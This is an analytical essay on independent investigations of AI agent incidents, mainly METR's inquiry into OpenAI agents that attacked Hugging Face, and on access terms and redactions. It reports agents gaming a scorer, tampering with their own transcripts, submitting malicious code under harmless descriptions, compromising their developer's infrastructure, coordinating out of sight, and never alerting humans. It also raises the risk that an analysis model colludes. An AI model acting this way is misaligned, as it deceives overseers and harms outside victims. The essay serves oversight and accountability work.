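The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR had publicly asked for. The table compares that access with what OpenAI gave METR and what Anthropic announced in September for the investigation of its four incidents.

| | METR's July proposal | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
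|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days, later extended to six | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual consent |
| Period | Enough to show whether there was a wider pattern | June 26 to July 13 | Includes transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Questions | What the agents did and why, how training led to it, and whether the planned remedies would work | Seven, about the agents' behaviour and the test | Not specified |
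| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300, with their chains of thought | "Wide-ranging access" |
| Running the model | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not specified |
| Training data | Searches using AI classifiers | None | Not specified |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees, who may share confidential information |

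METR also said that ablation tests would help. Researchers remove part of the training data and train the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests are the most direct way to find out where a behaviour came from, but probably the hardest item on the list to get, because they require the developer's computing power as well as its data.

METR had acknowledged that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI agreement fits that description fairly well. It met METR's request on interviews, largely met it on transcripts, and offered nothing on training.

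Anthropic's terms are clearly better on time, transcripts and staff. The company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although an extension formally needs both sides to agree. However, the Anthropic column lists what the company has promised, rather than access METR reports having received, as in the OpenAI column. Its column also has gaps for two of the things METR most wanted, and only METR's report will show whether it got them.

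The September agreement also appears to leave out the incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. It covers the four incidents from Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, had discussed the AISI incident alongside the company's own and said Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on those four incidents yet. In early October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the investigation as still under way. METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents in late November, when its latest entry was from November 5, and METR's home page featured none on December 5. Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, so the two sides may have extended the work, or METR may have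 finished investigating and still be preparing its report.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, including reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report. These reviews are separate from the incident investigation. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

In October, Anthropic offered METR considerably more access. CNA reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

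This could make the next incident much easier to investigate, because the team would already have access and would not have to negotiate terms during a crisis. It is unclear whether the October terms also govern the investigation of the four earlier incidents.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is developing three levels of access. Evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. A reader who sees that an "independent evaluator" examined Anthropic therefore needs to know the evaluator's level to judge how freely it could investigate and publish.

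### Whether such an inquiry is independent

Critics argue that the inquiry was independent in name only because OpenAI controlled the dates, questions and redactions. OpenAI can also decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident, and whether to give it free credits and high speed limits. This power can matter even without threats, since METR has acknowledged that wanting to keep developers willing to cooperate affected some of its judgment calls. OpenAI also gets public credit for letting outsiders in.

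Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, objects to the scope even though Redwood's chief scientist was on the team. He told the New York Times that the investigation covered a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", as The Indian Express reports. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism is persuasive because agents that control machines inside their developer's network may be able to interfere with the systems meant to catch them. The attack on Hugging Face naturally drew more attention because it had an outside victim.

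Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, questions whether secrecy justifies such tight limits. She points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear systems and aircraft, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

OpenAI's best defense is that, after signing, it invited the investigators back twice and gave them broader data when they found gaps, though it had no obligation to do so. METR believes this greatly strengthened the report. But both extensions added time and data without changing the seven questions or the dates. They address the complaint that METR saw too little of the attack, but not Shlegeris's complaint that it was looking at the wrong part.

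The other reply is that early access by consent is better than none. No law gave METR a right to enter. Because OpenAI was still investigating when METR arrived, the researchers' memories were fresh and METR could influence which data they collected. Without the agreement, the public would have had OpenAI's 38-page report, which covers the full two months of activity in less depth, but not METR's 91 pages on what the agents did and how they reasoned about it.

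That is a good argument for having accepted OpenAI's terms in July, but a weaker one for accepting them again, because a developer has little reason to offer broad terms if narrow ones earn it as much credit. Anthropic announced better terms about six weeks later, which suggests that investigators can still hope for more than OpenAI agreed to. But Reuters reported in October, according to CNA, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had only recently become more open in negotiations.

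METR's answers to the seven questions can fairly be called independent, but it would be misleading to apply that word to everything the public knows about the incident, because OpenAI remains the only source for much of it.

An investigator's independence also depends on ties to the developer that no access agreement mentions. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on September 18 about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or other reward should depend on the findings.

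METR's free credits seem to pass this test. OpenAI kept supplying them after METR shared early versions of its report, but nothing public suggests that they depended on what METR found. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, would have more difficulty passing, because Anthropic is paying it directly and, as Tom's Guide notes, the two companies already run a joint business group.

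METR's critics include David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who objects to its ties to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it, according to The Straits Times. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Its ties to Anthropic are more relevant to the Anthropic investigation than to the OpenAI one, and METR would do well to address them directly when it publishes.

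### Why developers give data out cautiously

An investigator who holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target for anyone who wants them. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, an attacker stole a key in March that gave METR access to publicly available AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because it normally uses models very heavily and partly because the credits were free, so it received no bill.

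The second incident involved material closer to what an incident investigation produces. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models systematically probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished test data accessible, and the database also contained some output from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring.

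METR puts information about developers' internal incidents in its most sensitive category, along with details of how developers design and train models. Nothing public links METR's security problems to the terms OpenAI set, but a developer that knew about those problems would have had good reason to keep a thousand unredacted transcripts in its own offices.

Developers also worry about leaks to competitors, because METR works with several of them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that this is why Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models. The METR team inside Anthropic works behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

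These concerns justify working on the developer's premises and partly explain why OpenAI kept its training methods out of the investigation, but they do not explain all the exclusions. METR could have examined how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or what the agents did after July 13, in the same rooms and under the same confidentiality rules. When a developer refuses a request, the investigator should ask what it is worried about. Working on site can reduce the risk of theft, and redaction can keep sensitive details out of the published report. If the developer still refuses, the investigator can at least ask for the right to report the refusal.

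## Choosing which findings to put before the public

An access agreement determines which questions an investigator may answer, but the investigator still has to decide which facts to look for, check and publish. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were millions of tokens long, so METR and Redwood had AI agents do most of the reading and chose from what the agents reported.

### Twelve searches

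METR ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. The selection worked like this:

1. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces short enough for the model to take in at once. They listed the entries most relevant to the behaviour, explained the context and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5.
2. For each search, another copy of Sol read the highest-rated entries and some random ones. It could also go back to the transcripts or have a further agent read one in full.
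3. That copy wrote up how common and how important the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples.
4. The investigators read what they could of these write-ups, along with many of the agents' messages and selected passages from the transcripts.

The random entries matter because the highest-rated ones show how bad a behaviour got but not how common it was. METR developed the rating scale with AI help, so AI influenced both what counted as important and how each entry was rated.

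| Search | What METR did with the results |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Used them to estimate that about 700 agents took part |
| Communication outside the main message board | Found several other channels |
| Deleting or editing messages | Found attempts but no successes |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | Read them quickly and saw no other major target except OpenAI itself |
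| Large joint projects | Had no time to read or use much of the analysis |
| Team structures and coordination | Had no time to read or use much of the analysis |
| Helping other agents without benefit to one's own task | Found many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Found some malicious code with harmless-looking descriptions |
| Evading automated security checks | Had no time to read or use much of the analysis, so took examples from an earlier search of about 285 transcripts |
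| Tampering with transcripts | Followed them up and found at least 96 affected transcripts |
| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | Found no evidence of it |
| Alerting humans | Found three to six agents that considered it and none that did it |

METR had surprisingly little time for the searches on joint projects and team structures, given that coordination between agents is the main subject of its report. The report still covers coordination well because it relies heavily on another method, tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But the unread results could contain evidence that the agents were less organised than they seemed.

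An investigator can easily miss a major finding. None of the eight searches that METR designed on its second visit to OpenAI was for transcript tampering, and an earlier search for deception had failed to pick up the successful tampering. The team discovered it only on the third visit, while following up that earlier search, and it became one of the report's three main findings. METR would probably have published without it if OpenAI had not invited the team back for that third visit.

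An investigator's definition of a behaviour can also greatly change how common it appears. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some of its earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50%. METR put the lower figure in the main text and explained the higher one in a footnote, so readers can see how much the figure depends on the definition.

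OpenAI's staff also had some influence on the selection. The investigators read some passages that OpenAI researchers had pointed out, and their first search for deception included transcripts that a researcher had identified as important. People who know the data can save an investigator days, but they will point to what they have already noticed. METR also searched randomly chosen transcripts, a sensible precaution.

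Investigators should record every search they run, including those that find nothing. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a striking result came from the only search or was selected from the results of many. METR ran several quick searches on its first visit, each over 10 to 30 transcripts, and no longer remembers what some of them were for.

### Thirty extracts

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR chose the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased some of the others. It put paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets within them for parts it was not sure it had understood.

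In its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR removed some of the longer reasoning extracts before publication, according to a comment Sato posted on METR's behalf. He said none of the removals had affected METR's conclusions.

The agents mostly reasoned in fragments full of private jargon. One agent, considering whether to give up its own task for the group, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR's paraphrases are in complete sentences, such as "Trying to get generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community". They are easier to follow, but probably make the agents seem more articulate and deliberate than the originals would. They also resolve ambiguities that a reader might have resolved differently.

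METR sometimes doubted its own interpretations. It paraphrased one agent's excitement about a new way to tamper with its transcript, but warned that it might have misunderstood the plan. The agent may have meant to alter its own submission or to interfere with the scoring system.

In another case, METR left an extract out altogether. In it, an agent that had just developed one of the most advanced tampering methods seemed unsure whether the method would fool the scorer. The agent's exact words would have helped readers judge how close the agents thought they were to a working cheat. But METR had not chosen that extract as one of the thirty, and feared that a paraphrase would seem more precise than it was.

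METR could have used one of the thirty to quote the agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. It only paraphrases that agent's reasoning, though it quotes the agent that carried on because its peers were doing the same. The refusal deserved to be quoted too, because it is evidence that an agent in the same situation could see what was wrong and stay out.

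The limit applied only to chains of thought. METR quoted many of the agents' messages to one another directly, with small removals. These messages show what the agents arranged, but their chains of thought are better evidence of what they intended. Readers can therefore check METR's account of coordination more easily than its account of intent. Even a directly quoted chain of thought does not prove intent, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its actions, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

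An investigator working under such a limit should save the original extracts for passages where the exact words matter and paraphrase the rest. It also helps to record where each extract came from before leaving the developer's offices. METR lost track of which agent had written one passage, and it added some examples after leaving, when it could no longer check them against the transcripts.

### Relying on a model that took part in the incident

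Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The Indian Express reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the three investigators, said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The agents' code words also confused it. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, said that no single AI could read all the data, so the AIs could form wrong impressions and pass them on to the team.

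METR gives an example of Sol adopting the agents' point of view. An agent in the incident used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave the code a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive.

METR then had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too. METR saw no outright lie in either account. But the example shows that a second opinion from another copy of the same model is a weak check, because that copy is likely to share the first one's bias.

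METR suspects that Sol's summaries made the agents look less deceptive than they were, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated. An investigator can allow for this possible bias when deciding how far to trust each finding. If Sol reported an act of deception anyway, it probably happened, but the absence of such a report is much weaker evidence that there was no deception. METR's finding that agents only rarely wrote about hiding from humans is therefore one of its less certain ones, and METR warns readers about this. Its claims about teamwork are more secure because they rest on message counts and the tracing of individual messages in addition to Sol's summaries.

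The evidence on motive is weaker than it looks. Analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. They classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. The scorer was probably the main motive, since the agents' own words often support that, but readers could mistake "97 out of 100" for a measurement when it is a count of AI judgments.

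METR also could not rule out deliberate deception by Sol. METR worried that reading about the agents' cooperation might make Sol more inclined to collude with them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. If he is right, investigators will become more dependent on the method that made this investigation possible as it becomes harder to trust.

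METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but the team did not have that time. When time is short, investigators can check the AI's work against something it did not produce. For example, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which confirmed that METR's estimates of those times were accurate to within a few minutes. Each main finding should have at least one such check, even if it is only a person reading a passage in full.

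### Concern about future cooperation

METR discloses in a footnote that it wanted developers to remain willing to invite investigators in, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators still stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions in scope.

That assurance covers the conclusions, but not which examples METR chose, what it put first or how strongly it worded things. Judgment calls in drafting would mostly affect those choices, so METR could be right about every conclusion and still have published a gentler report than the evidence justified.

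The investigators open their short public summary with the METR finding that agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. If the investigators had mainly wanted to please OpenAI, they would probably have opened with a different finding.

METR has also disagreed publicly with a developer that held redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed the separate review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. These cases show that METR is willing to publish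 unwelcome judgments, but they are weaker evidence of how it handled OpenAI, which had let outsiders into a live investigation and might not do so again.

It is harder to tell why some awkward facts appear where they do in the OpenAI report. In its answer to the question about prompts, METR mentions that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate, but it leaves this out of the main findings. A footnote contains the researchers' statement that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The limited scope could explain both choices, but so could a wish to keep OpenAI cooperative, and readers cannot tell which it was.

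The best evidence would come from comparing the draft METR sent OpenAI on August 19 with the version it published on August 26. METR had finished its work at OpenAI by then, with its last visit on August 16, so the differences would show fairly clearly what feedback and redaction had changed. The draft may contain confidential material, but someone both sides trust could compare the versions privately and report whether the emphasis had shifted. Failing that, an investigator could at least say which kinds of decisions the concern about cooperation affected. METR was honest in disclosing that it had made such judgment calls, but it gave no examples.

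On the public evidence, METR's claim that its conclusions stand is credible. Its choice of emphasis is something readers have to take on trust.

### Criteria for deciding what comes first

Severity is the natural starting point. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence). An investigator should also consider the harm the agent caused or could have caused, since an agent can be very deceptive about something trivial.

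A finding deserves more prominence if other developers can use it. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into features of the system, such as its training; features of the context, such as the task and available tools; and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Many developers give agents tests that may turn out to be impossible, so a finding about how agents respond to impossible tasks is widely useful. A fault in one company's configuration matters less to other developers unless they use the same software in the same way.

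Investigators should decide where a finding appears and how firmly to word it by the strength of the evidence. A count across all the transcripts can support a headline if people have confirmed it by reading the originals, but a single example that only an AI has read should not be used for one, however dramatic it is.

Risk of misuse and fairness to third parties usually affect how much detail to publish, but seldom justify leaving out a finding. An investigator can report that agents broke into a system without explaining how. Companies caught up in an incident also deserve fair treatment. METR made clear that agents had got into a sandbox that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal, not into Modal's own infrastructure. It also omitted the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected to the incident.

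Anthropic took a similar approach when it disclosed that its agents had tried to break into or interfere with government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company notified the agencies but did not name them, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The drawback is that readers cannot ask those agencies whether the account is right.

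Transcript tampering ranks high on these criteria. It is serious, even though METR saw only small tests, because the agents altered the records a developer would use to find out what they had done. Other developers that rely on transcripts should check whether their own agents could do the same. The evidence that the tampering happened is strong, because the false results were obvious once someone knew to look. The evidence on motive is weaker. In the cases METR saw, agents wrote only about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling humans, but Sol did most of the searching.

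METR was right to make tampering a main finding. Readers need to know that agents could make a transcript show something that had not happened, and roughly how often they did it. But METR also publicly explained the method, which is the part that could be misused, in more detail than most readers needed. Developers need the technical details to protect their systems, and an investigator can give them those details privately.

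The other finding worth testing is that no agent alerted a human. It ranks lower on METR's two scales because an agent can stay silent without going beyond its task or hiding anything, but it matters to any developer that hopes its agents will report one another. The search returned only ten possible examples of agents that thought of alerting someone, some of them false positives, and it may have missed others. But if an agent had actually reached a person, OpenAI would probably have learned of the attack before its own alarm went off on July 19.

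The agents' reasons for not reporting are less certain, because an analysis agent supplied them. Some agents apparently thought that reporting was not their job, and others raised the matter on the message board instead. Some saw no easy way to reach anyone, including one that wrote, "We can notify? No user." So the finding does not show what the agents would have done if they had a clear way to report. Another developer could test this by giving its agents one.

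Publishing this finding carries almost no risk of misuse and isn't unfair to anyone. METR included it in the body of the report but left it out of the opening summary. It belonged in the summary, with a note that the agents may have had no obvious way to raise the alarm.

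## Handling redactions and telling readers what is missing

After an investigator chooses its findings, the developer may still remove some of the facts behind them. METR accepted this condition from OpenAI and later from Anthropic, and the two companies probably would not have opened their records without it.

### Withholding a fact and controlling a conclusion

A right to redact lets a developer withhold confidential facts, but does not give it editorial control. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces a thread in which METR explained this difference when it published a risk assessment of four AI companies in May 2026. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but "had no editorial control".

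A conclusion can sometimes stand without the redacted fact. For example, if an investigator finds that nobody was watching a test, and the developer redacts the name of the monitoring software, readers still learn what went wrong.

Redacting a fact can prevent readers from checking a conclusion that depends on it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR wanted to know how much of the agents' activity it had missed because of container resets, which returned an agent's isolated working environment to an earlier state and erased the record of its recent work. One calculation suggested that resets had erased the record of 7.5% of the agents' running time. METR thinks this overstates the lost activity and published an estimate of 3–4%, but OpenAI removed the reasons for the lower figure. The redaction matters little here because METR got a consistent result by tracing a sample of messages back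 to the agents that wrote them. Without that second method, readers would have had to take METR's correction on trust.

A conclusion can also be confidential. Suppose METR had found that one of OpenAI's training techniques made agents obey strangers. METR could not have reported this without revealing the technique, so if OpenAI had redacted the technique as confidential, it would also have removed the finding. Training was out of scope, so this problem did not arise.

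OpenAI's redaction right, read literally, covered most of what was new in METR's report, because it applied to any non-public information and METR's findings came largely from transcripts that no other outsider had seen. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI used the right to suppress a conclusion, and it let METR publish that agents had falsified records. But METR's editorial control depended partly on OpenAI not using the right as broadly as its wording allowed.

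### The procedure in the OpenAI case

The two sides handled redactions like this:

1. At the outset, OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of the work in general.
2. METR sent OpenAI its drafts, and OpenAI identified non-public information that it wanted removed. It also gave other feedback, which it had no right to impose.
3. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides looked for wording they could both accept to tell readers about the gap.
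4. METR put a redaction summary statement on the first page. If something important was missing and they could not agree how to describe it, METR would use the statement to warn readers.

The possibility of a warning gives the investigator some bargaining power. If a developer refuses to let readers know about an important gap, the report may open with a warning that something is missing, which would probably attract more attention than a bland footnote. This works only if the developer cannot remove the warning too. METR lists scope and terms as protected, but does not say whether OpenAI could have objected to the statement itself.

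METR stated that, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

METR did not promise in that sentence to mark every removal, and OpenAI may have removed a good deal. METR vouches only that the unmarked removals were unimportant, which is a matter of judgement. The four-company assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, opens with a nearly identical statement. METR acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims, and that it did not note these removals because it did not consider them important enough.

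Importance is also relative to METR's own conclusions, which are its answers to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. How OpenAI trained the main model could matter a great deal to another developer and still be unimportant to those conclusions.

The statement also does not cover evidence that METR never received. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems for other evidence.

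Readers cannot check the statement directly, because only people who work for OpenAI or took part in the investigation know what OpenAI removed. The statement is still useful because it makes a specific claim that a leak or a lawsuit could later disprove. That would damage METR's reputation, so METR has a good reason to be careful.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for nearly all the removals that METR marked. Apart from the limit on quoted chains of thought, they were mostly of these kinds:

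| What OpenAI removed | What METR published instead | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for the scale of the test, including agents' budgets | Rough descriptions, such as "tens of thousands of agents" and "large budget" | A way to judge how much computing power such an attack takes |
| Parts of agents' names and messages | The rest of the text, with labels in brackets | Very little |
| Context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model | A note that OpenAI had removed it | Clues to where the behaviour came from |
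| The number and frequency of container resets, and how agents studied them | A chart showing that resets came in waves | The size of the waves |
| Parts of METR's methods for dating actions and estimating lost activity | The results, with some checks on them | The means to repeat the calculations |

The training context is the most serious omission. METR says the main model was not built to misbehave, but to judge whether other models might act the same way, readers need to know how OpenAI trained this one.

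The redactions about resets are less harmful than they look. Agents studied resets partly because a reset might erase the part of a transcript that showed them cheating, so the subject bears on one of METR's main findings. But METR says it does not think the missing details were material to understanding the incident or what the agents were attempting. That statement is more useful than the general one on the first page because readers know which gap it refers to. METR also warns that it may have rounded the numbers in its chart of resets in a way it deliberately does not describe, so the chart is good evidence of when the waves came but not of their exact size.

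The marked removals fit OpenAI's explanation fairly well. Most concern computing, training and infrastructure, which would interest competitors, and OpenAI let METR publish plenty of embarrassing material. The training context is harder to judge because it could be both valuable to a rival and embarrassing to OpenAI, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

### How METR's other reports compare

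When a developer writes its own report, an outside reviewer can check the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions "on balance", and that the public version marked the redactions accurately. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Nobody outside the negotiation has publicly assessed OpenAI's redactions to the Hugging Face report.

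Such a check can miss evidence that the developer leaves out without marking a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, and only summarized the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

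METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of that report, each with an appendix on the differences between them. An incident investigator usually could not publish an unredacted draft, but could publish a list of the kinds of changes it made between drafts and the reasons for them.

METR had more independence in publishing the Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, than in some of its earlier work, which it could not publish without a company's approval. The four companies received a courtesy draft a week before the planned release and had no right to block publication. However, METR had let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. If a fifth company had joined and withdrawn, readers would not know, and METR's redaction statement would still be accurate because it covers only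 the companies that stayed.

In their October 2026 review of another Anthropic risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues said that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learn that they should lower their opinion of the monitoring, but not by how much. Anthropic had a veto over the review and, to its credit, let this stand.

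### The November 2026 report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most heavily redacted of these reports. Although it isn't about an incident, it shows what happens when a developer removes most of the evidence and leaves the conclusions. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

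METR sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's account in a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's terms were still better than OpenAI's in two respects. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR also had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR described these terms in its redaction summary, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

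METR made full use of that right by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and by acknowledging that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the same data differently, but they could not see it.

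Readers can partly check the main estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure from benchmark scores was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders can see that the two figures are close, but cannot reproduce the step from one to the other. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

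METR's view of the next 12 months is much harder to assess because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in its final assessment. Its view is best read as an informed opinion from people who have seen the data.

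METR's interviews, about 15 of them, excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to provide. Anthropic also removed METR's detailed description of the data METR had received, leaving a summary.

METR uses the word "independent" in the titles of both this assessment and its Hugging Face investigation. It reached its own conclusions in both, but readers of the Hugging Face report can see far more of the evidence.

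### The developers' case for redaction

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still weighing.

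Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason for redaction when the secret is a way to speed up AI development. It is a weaker reason when the report describes a misalignment incident, since a rival cannot build a better model just by learning that OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts. It does apply to some of the details, because a competitor could learn how OpenAI runs large experiments from the agents' budgets and the frequency of resets. Long extracts of a model's reasoning might also help another company train a model to imitate it.

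Security is usually a better reason than others to redact an incident report, because most readers can understand an incident without the details of an unfixed flaw.

Developers can also point out that a company that publishes a trade secret loses it for good, but can lift a redaction later. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing at first and to review redactions after a fixed period. Secrets about AI models lose value quickly, and a flaw is much less sensitive once everyone has fixed it. An investigator could ask for a review date in the access agreement.

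The risk of helping rivals does not justify keeping the evidence from everyone. A government expert or a second outside reviewer could examine it under a confidentiality agreement without revealing it to competitors.

A more practical defence of redactions is that the public might otherwise get nothing. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions to the November report, but wrote that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it". The Hugging Face case supports this view. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's own technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Even with a limit of thirty extracts, METR gave readers much more of it.

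### The critics' case

Critics worry that a right to redact gives a developer extra leverage when it also controls the investigator's future access. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Some of the evidence for this comes from METR itself, which disclosed in that report that its wish for good working relationships influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions.

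An investigator accepts smaller removals because contesting every one may use up goodwill it needs for a more important dispute. Each concession may be reasonable, but readers cannot see the concessions, and several small removals can make a report vaguer or more favorable to the developer than the investigator would have chosen.

The November report is good evidence that this leverage has limits. METR told the public plainly that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which an organisation afraid to offend Anthropic would not have done. The leverage probably affects small points more than central ones. An investigator may decide that arguing over one number isn't worth damaging a relationship, but METR would have lost its credibility if it had kept quiet about so much missing evidence.

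On balance, a right to redact is acceptable in an incident investigation if the investigator can publish its conclusions without approval and tell readers how much those conclusions depend on missing evidence. The OpenAI agreement did not clearly guarantee either condition, although the published report came reasonably close to meeting both. Future agreements could also name someone both sides trust to settle disputes over redactions, so that an investigator who objects to one does not have to either fight the developer or give in.

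### A checklist for judging a redacted report

- **Look for a redaction statement and the terms behind it.** If there is neither, assume that the developer could have removed anything.
- **Find out whether the developer could block a conclusion.** A right of approval clearly allows this. A right to remove any non-public information may allow it too, if the conclusion is itself new.
- **Compare the scope with your own question.** An investigator can honestly call a missing fact unimportant to its conclusions when it is exactly the fact you need.
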